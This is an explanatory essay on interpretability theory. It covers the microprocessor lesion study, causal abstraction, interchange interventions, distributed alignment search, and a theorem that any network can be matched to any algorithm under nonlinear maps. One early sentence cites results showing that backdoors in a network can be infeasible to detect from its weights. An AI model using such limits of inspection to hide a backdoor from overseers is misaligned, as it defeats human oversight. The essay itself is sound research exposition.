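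These results contradict the view that being able to observe and disturb everything in a network offers a shortcut to understanding it. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* describes this view as folklore in the cognitive sciences. Full access makes each test quick and exact, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests. However, the results concern the worst case. Programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with thousands of variables because the problems that arise in practice are often easier than the hardest ones, and trained networks may be similar. Researchers therefore use search methods that often work well but don't guarantee the smallest circuit. Cryptographic results such as those in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) show that some properties of a network can be infeasible to detect from its weights.

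The researcher chooses to ask whether ten units suffice and decides what counts as removing the others. Given those choices, whether ten units suffice on a given input is a definite fact about the network, and a researcher who cannot find out is ignorant of it as they would be of any other undiscovered fact.

### A microprocessor under full observation

We can infer little from worst-case proofs about how researchers would fare with a real system of modest size. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system for which they already had the right higher-level description. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope photographs of the silicon. A simulator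 built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Engineers describe this chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads instructions from memory, such as an instruction to add the numbers in two one-byte stores called registers. The circuit that does the addition is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. The number in a register is a higher-level variable built from eight stored bits. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, so Jonas and Kording could tell exactly what their analyses missed.

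In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. The transistors necessary for only one game perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that other programs can use as well, though a neuroscientist who found similar cells in a brain might call them "Donkey Kong cells". Each intervention established a true causal fact, whether a game starts without that transistor, but did not show what the transistor was for.

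The other analyses had mixed results. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real higher-level quantities, but no analysis recovered the hierarchy of registers and adders.

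Better methods might have revealed how the chip works. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told *Communications of the ACM* that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests a more promising experiment. A researcher could set the voltages on a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to learn the logic gates, and then move up to adders. Jonas and Kording concede that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that controlling the code it ran would have made the lesions more informative. They conclude that neuroscientists would fail with their current approaches, which leaves open whether other approaches would succeed.

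These objections are right about the methods, but they also show that the difficulty lies in identifying modules. Benster's plan works upwards through the chip's modules, so someone has to know or guess which transistors belong together. A good engineer could probably do this for a chip with 3,510 transistors and a tidy layout. Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain has modules of this kind, and the same doubt applies to trained networks.

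The comparison with a chip has another weakness. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading", partly because a computer's software is separate from its hardware. The 6502 has the same wiring whichever game it runs, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in memory outside the chip. But a trained network's weights contain much of what is specific to its tasks, so removing a unit could reveal more about a particular behaviour than disabling a transistor did.

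The 6502 gives realists some support, because its adders existed before anyone analysed the data and even though six or seven standard methods failed. But people are confident that "adder" is the right description largely because engineers designed the chip that way, and nobody designed the internal parts of a trained network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial substitute for this design knowledge. It is a benchmark that scores methods on whether they recover the relevant causal pathways or particular causal variables, across four tasks and five models. Any such benchmark needs cases where researchers have some idea of the answer. Lindsay warns that testing on hand-picked, easily understood cases may produce methods that find only the simple mechanisms people already expect.

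### A complete description that nobody understands

A simple account of how a large network works may not exist, which would explain why nobody has found one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is contained in millions of weights. These weights and the network's elementary operations describe it completely, yet Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights and operations. Adding the training code to the description shows how the network came about, but still does not explain how it tells the two apart.

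Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people can understand a system only if it has a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. The rules of Go are also short, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well, despite centuries of instructional books. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions meant nothing to a human reader. They attribute this to the many facts people know about the world that do not follow from any general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that performs as well as people do has to store such facts.

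Lillicrap and Kording contrast a brain with a gas, which a physicist can describe by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and so may each unit in a trained network. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, there would be no good coarse-grainings to choose among, because none would be both accurate and short enough to grasp.

But the argument seems to move too quickly from what a network stores to how it works. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but the method for looking up a number is easy to learn. Similarly, a network could store a vast number of arbitrary facts and retrieve them all by one simple procedure. A short description of that procedure would be an achievement even if it left out the facts. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they accept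 that a lossy summary, such as a simplified model of how people move their eyes, can be useful.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) offers a standard for such summaries, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone who understands a network should be able to say something about its behaviour without simulating it in detail. By this standard, the sum s provides a small piece of understanding, because anyone who knows that s is negative knows that y is 0 without running anything. A good coarse-graining reduces the computation needed to work out some facts that have not yet been computed, so the choice of units is closely connected to the amount of computation required.

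Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the training objective, which people can describe briefly. But these alone don't determine the trained network. Most of the information in the weights comes from the training data, which the finished graph doesn't include.

### History and future inputs

Nobody can tell from a final weight of 3 whether it started at 5 and fell or started at 1 and rose. The same is true of much larger events in training. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then quite suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network usually becomes simpler inside during the change, as though it had discarded its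 stored examples for a more general method. Someone who received only the finished weights would see the general method but could not tell whether a long period of memorising had come before it.

Developers can record a network's training history by saving the weights at regular intervals, and they can repeat the whole run. But this history is a separate record, which a complete reading of the final graph does not include. The graph also doesn't show which of the network's properties would have appeared in any network trained for the same task and which are accidents of one run. To find that out, researchers have to train other networks and compare them.

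The graph also doesn't specify which inputs a network will receive in use, and those inputs affect which higher-level variables are useful. In the earlier example, the product m = h1 × h2 was a poor guide to y = ReLU(h1 + h2). But if every input the network receives happens to make h2 equal to 1, then m equals h1 and y = ReLU(m + 1), so the product predicts the output perfectly even though the graph hasn't changed. A researcher can still expose the difference between m and s by setting h2 to 2, but no one can learn from the weights whether the network will ever receive an input that makes h2 equal to 2.

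### What an activation is about

Researchers often say that a unit detects boats or that a direction in activation space stands for positive sentiment. Williams and colleagues note that the word "feature" blurs the distinction philosophers make between a vehicle, which is an internal component such as a unit or a pattern of activations, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents, such as boats. On their definition, a representation has the function of encoding information about something outside the system and thereby guiding suitable behaviour.

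Full access reveals everything about the vehicle, including what activates it and what it affects, and this settles some disputes about content. Williams and colleagues describe attempts to locate a language model's beliefs by training a probe, a small classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes often detected something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. They showed this by testing the probes on other statements, so more computation could correct the mistake.

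Other disputes would remain after any amount of computation. For example, a unit might become active for every photograph of a boat and also for a few photographs of docks. One researcher says that the unit represents boats and makes mistakes about docks. Another says that it represents boats-or-docks and never makes a mistake. They agree about the unit's activation on every possible input and about all its effects, so reading more activations wouldn't help. They disagree about what the unit is supposed to do, which the graph doesn't specify.

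Philosophers have proposed several accounts of this standard of correctness. On historical accounts, a heart's function is to pump blood rather than make a noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. By the same reasoning, the unit represents boats if training shaped it as it did because it responded to boats, and its response to docks was a side effect. Other accounts appeal to a match between the structure of a network's activations and that of some part of the world. Geiger and colleagues emphasise a component's role in a working system, including its causes and effects. All these accounts relate the vehicle to something else, whether past training, the surroundings or the rest of the system, and in most cases at least part of that lies outside the graph.

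The accounts can also conflict. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights, the unit in the new network would not have the function of detecting boats under a purely historical account. Under an account based only on present causal role, it would have the same function as the original unit. Inspecting the two networks could not settle the dispute, because their graphs are identical. One could avoid the dispute by describing only activations and their effects, without reference to content. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a unit detects boats, and such claims are a large part of what interpretability researchers hope to establish.

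A component's content also depends on how the network is coarse-grained. Geiger and colleagues argue that what a component represents depends partly on which algorithm it helps to implement, and the description of that algorithm helps determine which components count as units. If the rules for matching a network to an algorithm are too loose, researchers can attribute almost any content to its components.

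### How much of the claim survives

The claim that only coarse-graining is left holds for an idealised researcher who can carry out any computation and asks only about facts that the graph determines. Real researchers can run a network on only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and many of their questions about function and content are not purely about the graph.

Even the idealised researcher has less to choose than the claim suggests. The question of which higher-level variables to use has no answer until someone states a criterion. Once the criterion is exact, it is a matter of fact which groupings satisfy it, however hard that is to find out. For example, a researcher could look for a group of at most ten units that gives the same output on these inputs when all the other units are set to zero. There may be no such group, or there may be several. The researcher still has to choose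 the criterion, and to choose between groupings if more than one satisfies it. A realist therefore has to find something in the network itself that favours one criterion over the others.

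## When is a simpler causal model a correct coarse-graining of a network?

A simpler causal model is a correct coarse-graining of a network if intervening and coarse-graining give the same result in either order. This test, called causal abstraction, is mathematically exact, but whether a model passes depends on which translations and interventions the researcher allows.

### One equation for two levels

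Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced a relation between causal models called exact transformation, which uses two maps. The first, τ (tau), turns the values of all the variables in a low-level model L into values for all the variables in a high-level model H. The second, ω (omega), turns each allowed intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write L_i for the low-level model after intervention i, and Run(L_i) for the values its variables take when it runs. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed i,

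τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the equation also covers ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues use this version for models without randomness. The original compares probability distributions instead of single values.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, because otherwise H could describe operations that nobody can carry out. ω must also preserve inclusion between interventions. If one low-level intervention removes a light bulb and another removes that bulb and one more, the high-level version of the larger intervention must include the high-level version of the smaller one.

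Total cholesterol shows how a badly chosen variable fails. Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and researchers tested this by putting patients on different diets. Some trials found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found that raising it reduced heart disease. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it.

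Suppose a patient starts with 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. One diet raises LDL to 150 and another raises HDL to 70, so both bring the total to 200. At the higher level these are the same intervention, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. But raising LDL makes heart disease more likely and raising HDL makes it less likely, so the left-hand sides differ. No model in which the total is the only cause of heart disease can satisfy the equation, whatever function it uses. The product m = h1 × h2 failed as a summary of two activations for the same reason.

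Total cholesterol would be a correct higher-level variable if every allowed diet changed only LDL. Whether a simpler model is correct therefore depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a campaign that can show two advertisements to 99 voters. A higher-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's total and the winner. This model works if the campaign can intervene only on the advertisements. An intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart at the higher level, because it doesn't determine the group's total.

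### Separate groups for separate variables

Beckers and Halpern argued that exact transformation is too permissive. One problem is that two models can have the same probabilities but different causal relationships. Let X be 0 or 1 and let U be a fair coin toss. In one model, Y is 1 if X and U differ. In another, Y equals U. Y is 1 half the time in both models, whatever value X is set to, so each is an exact transformation of the other. But changing X changes Y on every toss in the first model and never in the second. Another problem is that a researcher can choose ω separately from τ, and can therefore choose an ω that disguises real differences between interventions.

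Beckers and Halpern therefore tightened the definition in steps:

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two sides of the equation agree for the allowed interventions |
| Uniform transformation | Their agreement doesn't depend on a special choice of probabilities |
| Abstraction | τ determines which interventions correspond |
| Strong abstraction | All potential high-level interventions count, not only a chosen list |
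| Constructive abstraction | Each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables |

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion and singles out its use for AI models.

A constructive abstraction of a network divides its activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and possibly one for activations to ignore. A function for each high-level variable computes its value from the activations in its group. These choices fix both τ and ω. An intervention on a high-level variable corresponds to setting its whole group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that every constructive abstraction combines three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values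 that make no difference at the higher level.

### A network that compares two pairs

The units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) from the earlier examples belong to a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its four inputs form two pairs, and each input is 0 or 1. The network has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal numbers. The first hidden layer has four units:

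- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second hidden layer has four more:

- v1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − u3 − u4) and v2 = ReLU(u3 + u4 − u1 − u2)
- v3 = ReLU(u1 + u2) and v4 = ReLU(u3 + u4)

The output is y = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 0.99v3 − 0.99v4). An output of 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "unlike".

The sum u1 + u2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and u3 + u4 is the size of the difference within the second. The units v1 and v2 together measure how far apart these two sizes are.

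| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | Alike |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | Alike |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | Unlike |

The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, the second input would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly output "unlike". They also can't be −1, because the third input would then give 0.

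The simpler model has two intermediate variables, P and Q. P is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if it is unequal, and Q does the same for the second pair. The answer R is 1 ("alike") if P and Q have the same value. The mapping from the network to this model assigns u1 and u2 to P, u3 and u4 to Q, and y to R. P is 1 when u1 = u2, Q is 1 when u3 = u4, and R is 1 when y is 0. The mapping ignores the second hidden layer.

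### Swapping values between runs

The three runs in the table show that the model gets some answers right. Researchers test whether P and Q have the causal roles that the model assigns to them by using interchange interventions, which set part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input.

On the base input (1, 0, 0, 0), the network answers "unlike". On the source input (0, 1, 0, 1), u3 is 0 and u4 is 1. If we copy these two values into the run on the base input and leave u1 at 1 and u2 at 0, the second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the output becomes 0, and the network answers "alike".

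In the simpler model, the base input gives P = 0 and Q = 1, and the source gives Q = 0. Copying Q from the source makes P and Q both 0, so R is 1, which also means "alike". That answer is wrong for the base input, whose second pair is equal, but it correctly predicts the altered network's output.

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for P and another 256 for Q. Replacing both variables from two different sources adds 4,096 combinations. The two levels agree every time because the second hidden layer uses only the sums u1 + u2 and u3 + u4. On binary inputs each sum is 0 or 1, which leaves four cases, and the output is right in all of them.

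The simpler model and the network can disagree when u1 and u2 take values that no input produces. If both are set to 5 and the second pair is left equal, the rule "P is 1 when u1 = u2" makes P equal to 1, so the simpler model gives "alike". But the network computes u1 + u2 = 10 and outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "unlike". Geiger and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule for P only to values that occur on some input.

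The range of inputs also matters, because the claim that this network computes P and Q and compares them is true for binary inputs but false for some others. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the correct output is "alike", but the network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and outputs "unlike". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

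For a trained network, nobody knows the rules for P and Q in advance, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe how to get them from ordinary runs. The researcher runs every input through both models and pairs the values in each group of activations with the value of the corresponding high-level variable. This step alone can rule out a grouping. Suppose someone matches P to u3 and u4. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both make u3 and u4 zero, but P is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no rule can determine P from u3 and u4.

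Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the two models give the same output. It is 100 percent for the hand-built network. This score is a weaker test than the full equation, which also compares intermediate values. For example, a network whose output never changes would score 100 percent against any simpler model with the same constant output, whatever intermediate variables that model had.

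### Changing the coordinates

Nothing in training requires P and Q to be stored in separate groups of units. If both are spread over the same units, no grouping of single activations will separate them. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a step before the grouping, which they call translation. It re-describes the activations with an invertible function, here called an alignment map, so the original values can be recovered.

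An example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, is small enough to work through. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

- h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the inputs rotated by that angle. The network gives the right answer for all four inputs.

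Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 stores the first input and h2 the second. The base input (0, 1) gives h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. If h1 stored the first input, copying its source value into the base run would change the output to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the proposal fails.

Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, r1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and r2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equal x1 and x2. Copying r1 from the source, keeping r2 from the base, and rotating the result forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true" as the proposal requires. The two tests use the same network weights and differ only in the coordinates used to describe the hidden layer.

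Geiger and colleagues combine the two steps into abstraction-under-translation. A high-level model H is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if H is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from a permitted class. They propose this as an account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

### Finding a rotation in a trained network

In the small example the right rotation is visible in the weights, but in a trained network someone has to find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from examples. It runs a base input and one or more source inputs, rotates the activations of a chosen layer, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the sources into the base run, and rotates the result back. It then compares the network's output with the simpler model's output after the corresponding swap.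 Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

They trained a network with three hidden layers on a larger version of the equality task, in which each object was a list of random numbers. The network answered perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training. They then compared it with three simpler models that also solve the task. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies for the first hidden layer. Guessing would score about 0.5.

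| Intermediate variables in the simpler model | Neuron groups found by search | Neuron groups closest to the learned rotation | Best learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

No model came close to matching the network on raw neurons. After a rotation, the model with both equalities matched perfectly, but the model that stores the first object still did no better than guessing. The method can therefore reject a model that gets every answer right. The best score for the model with both equalities was 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third.

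The failure on raw neurons is less certain than the success after rotation, because the search covered only sliding windows of neurons and missed the better grouping in the third column. A layer of 16 neurons allows 3^16 assignments, about 43 million, if each neuron can belong to one variable, the other or neither. The scores for the rotations are the best of three attempts, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so some may be slightly too high.

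A more serious worry is that a flexible enough search might find a match in any network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. In small networks, the search could not raise the match score. As the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input, the score rose because the search had more random structure to choose from. The small-network result makes it unlikely that the perfect match in a trained layer of 16 units came from the search alone, but the same score in a very large layer would be weaker evidence.

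A causal model can also score perfectly while mislabeling what the network stores. In a second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implied another when they differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found coordinates that seemed to store whether the first word implied the second, with a perfect score. But the researchers could split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the network had apparently stored the two words themselves rather than the relation between them. The same split failed on the equality network, with an accuracy of 0.51, which suggests that this network had kept the equality and discarded the objects.

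### When the match is nearly right

Few networks trained on realistic tasks will satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers also measure how closely a simpler model satisfies it. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' framework, the researcher chooses how to compare two sets of high-level values, what probability to give each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, scores each intervention 1 if the two models' outputs match and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

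One example approximates ordinary addition with a model that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. It is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely.

A researcher might care more about the largest error, which is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the largest error over all the allowed interventions. It also shows that, under certain conditions, a computer can efficiently find a slightly altered low-level model that the simpler model fits exactly, so an approximate description of the network would exactly describe a slightly altered version of it.

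Whether we judge a coarse-graining by its average error or its largest error also matters for the computational graph. The graph is an excellent coarse-graining of the hardware by average error, but a single near tie between two tokens can make it score much worse by largest error.

### Whether a network has causes in it

All of this assumes that a network is a causal model. Some readers may doubt this because causal models in medicine describe events in the world and usually include chance, whereas a network's graph is deterministic mathematics, and mathematical relations such as 3 + 2 = 5 aren't causal.

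The result of an intervention is well defined with or without probabilities, so the absence of chance isn't a serious obstacle. The comparison with arithmetic has more force, but it applies to functions rather than to programs. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so it has no intermediate values to change. Programs compute such values in a certain order, and programmers reason about causes among them when debugging. Two programs that compute the same function can behave differently when someone overwrites an intermediate value. Geiger and colleagues therefore count programs and circuits as computational models and exclude descriptions that only specify a function.

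They also treat implementation as a relation between two abstract causal models. To claim that a physical system implements an algorithm, a researcher first needs a causal model of that system. For a neural network, the graph can serve as this model, though the claim that it fits the chip is empirical. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained, so if the graph fits the chip and the simpler model fits the graph, the simpler model also fits the chip.

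### Variables that depend on each other by definition

In a causal model, a researcher can normally set each variable independently of the others. This isn't possible when variables are related by definition. If a model contains h1, h2 and their sum s, nobody can set h1 and h2 both to 2 and s to 5. The same is true of LDL, HDL and total cholesterol. A higher-level variable therefore has to go in a separate model, where it replaces the quantities that define it.

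Two higher-level variables can also conflict. Suppose we replace h1 and h2 with their sum s and their product m. If s is 0, then h2 is −h1 and m is −h1², which is never positive, so no intervention can make s equal to 0 and m equal to 1. Constructive abstraction avoids such conflicts because its groups don't overlap, so setting one group never restricts another. Using the sum s and the difference d = h1 − h2 also avoids them, because every pair of values for s and d corresponds to exactly one pair for h1 and h2.

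Setting a variable s = h1 + h2 to 7 has no definite meaning until we choose a second variable to hold fixed. Suppose h1 is 2 and h2 is 3, so that s is 5 and d = h1 − h2 is −1. If we hold d fixed, setting s to 7 makes h1 = 3 and h2 = 4. If we hold h2 fixed, it makes h1 = 4 and leaves h2 at 3. A unit that computes ReLU(h1 + h2) gives 7 in both cases, but a unit that computes ReLU(h2) gives 4 in the first and 3 in the second. Setting h1 in the original graph leaves h2 unchanged, whereas what stays unchanged when we set s depends on the choice of coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses rotations and holds fixed everything orthogonal to the coordinates it changes, which is a reasonable convention but not one the network requires.

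*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It replaces x1 with a new variable that is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and keeps x2 as it is. Setting x1 to 0 in the old description then gives the new variable whatever value x2 has, rather than a fixed value. The equation for exact transformation still holds, but the new variables no longer correspond to separate groups of the old ones.

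If a researcher has divided a network's variables into groups, any invertible change within each group provably preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups. So does moving variables to new positions, as long as the groups move with them. Any other change provably breaks at least one such abstraction, although a particular one may survive. An alignment map that mixes groups therefore keeps all the information in the network but can change what counts as a simple intervention on it.

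### What the definition leaves to the researcher

The theory gives a test for a proposed coarse-graining, and many coarse-grainings of the same network can pass it. For the hand-built equality network, those that pass include the network itself, the model with P and Q, a model that keeps P and computes the answer from P and the last two inputs, and a bare table of inputs and answers. In the trained network, the first two simpler models in the results table both reached 0.99 or better. These results are compatible because the second model leaves out one of the first model's variables. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no rule for choosing among exact transformations.

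These models differ only in how much they leave out, so one could accept them all as more and less detailed versions of one account. Translations produce models that are harder to reconcile. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the equality task that computes P as the first does but has no variable for Q. Another part of the circuit computes the answer directly from all four inputs. An observer can still recover Q, because Q is 1 exactly when P and the answer have the same value. This re-description is invertible, and it turns the second circuit into the first.

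Interventions in the re-described circuit are awkward because setting P to 0 while leaving Q alone also requires rewiring the part that computes the answer, so that it depends only on the last two inputs and gives 1 when they differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really compare the pairs one at a time. Geiger and colleagues recognise this intuition but think it is about which explanations are good. They accept that the second circuit implements the first algorithm if the permitted translations include this one, but they hold that some true claims of this kind don't explain much.

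Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations the researcher permits, and the definition doesn't specify them. If every invertible function were permitted, almost any network would implement almost any algorithm that solves its task. Most interpretability research permits only linear functions such as rotations. This restriction would miss a scheme that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Those networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no rotation separates the two.

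## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

If researchers may use any alignment map, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm that solves the same task. Philosophers argued for a similar conclusion about rocks and walls decades earlier, and their critics responded with requirements similar to those of causal abstraction.

### Rocks and walls that compute

Geiger and colleagues trace an early account of computation to Hilary Putnam. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its states to the computation's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. Putnam later argued, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that such mappings are too easy to find. Suppose a machine passes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock's molecules keep moving, so the rock is in a different physical state each second, and we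 can call these states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any sequence of states. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that, on this kind of account, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

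Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are computational states. If a rock runs every computation, running a particular one can't be what gives something a mind. Putnam drew a weaker conclusion about computations with inputs and outputs. The system must give the right outputs for its inputs, but any system that does so would count as running every program that gives those outputs.

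In 1996 David Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. A real machine would move to state B whenever it was in state A, but the mapping doesn't cover what a slightly warmer rock would have done. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to hold for states that might have occurred but didn't. This isn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet the condition for any machine without inputs. The clock gives each moment its own state, and the unused dial settings can stand for the runs that didn't happen. Chalmers therefore also required that, where a computer's state is a list of values, as it is for most computers, each value correspond to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal links between the parts.

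Constructive abstraction makes both demands. It uses interventions to test what would have happened, and its separate parts are non-overlapping groups of activations. But an alignment map weakens the second demand, because each new coordinate can depend on every activation in a layer. The parts are then separate only in the new coordinates, so Putnam's argument could apply again.

### The theorem

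Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree under every interchange intervention. This includes interventions that copy values from runs already altered by another interchange intervention. The map re-describes each layer separately and may use any invertible function. Some of the assumptions concern transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

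| Assumption | Reason to accept it |
|---|---|
| A numbered list could include every possible input | Texts are finite strings of tokens, and digital images have finitely many pixels and colours |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | It holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output | Language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice |
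| The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit per layer | Modern networks have far more units than most algorithms have variables |
| The network gives the right answer on every input | Researchers rarely look for an algorithm in a network that fails at the task |

The earlier network with a rotated hidden layer, which answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, shows how the proof works. The proof's first step gives each input a number and writes that number into every new coordinate:

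| Input | h1 | h2 | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate alone now identifies the input. A researcher can match the first coordinate to any variable of any algorithm, because the input determines the variable's value.

Suppose the algorithm stores the first input and then combines it with the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first coordinate from the source gives (4, 2). The algorithm takes a first input of 1 from the source and a second input of 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". No ordinary run produces (4, 2), so whoever builds the map can choose which activations (4, 2) stands for. Choosing h1 = 5 and h2 = 5 makes the network output "true" as well, matching the algorithm.

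A different algorithm first checks whether the inputs are equal, then answers "true" if they are equal and the first input is 1. In the same swap, it takes "equal" from the source and a first input of 0 from the base, so it answers "false". The network also answers "false" if (4, 2) stands for h1 = −5 and h2 = −5. There are 12 such mixed pairs, and the layer has infinitely many unused activations to assign to them. The same weights therefore match both algorithms perfectly. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer and pair up the leftover activations so that each map is invertible everywhere.

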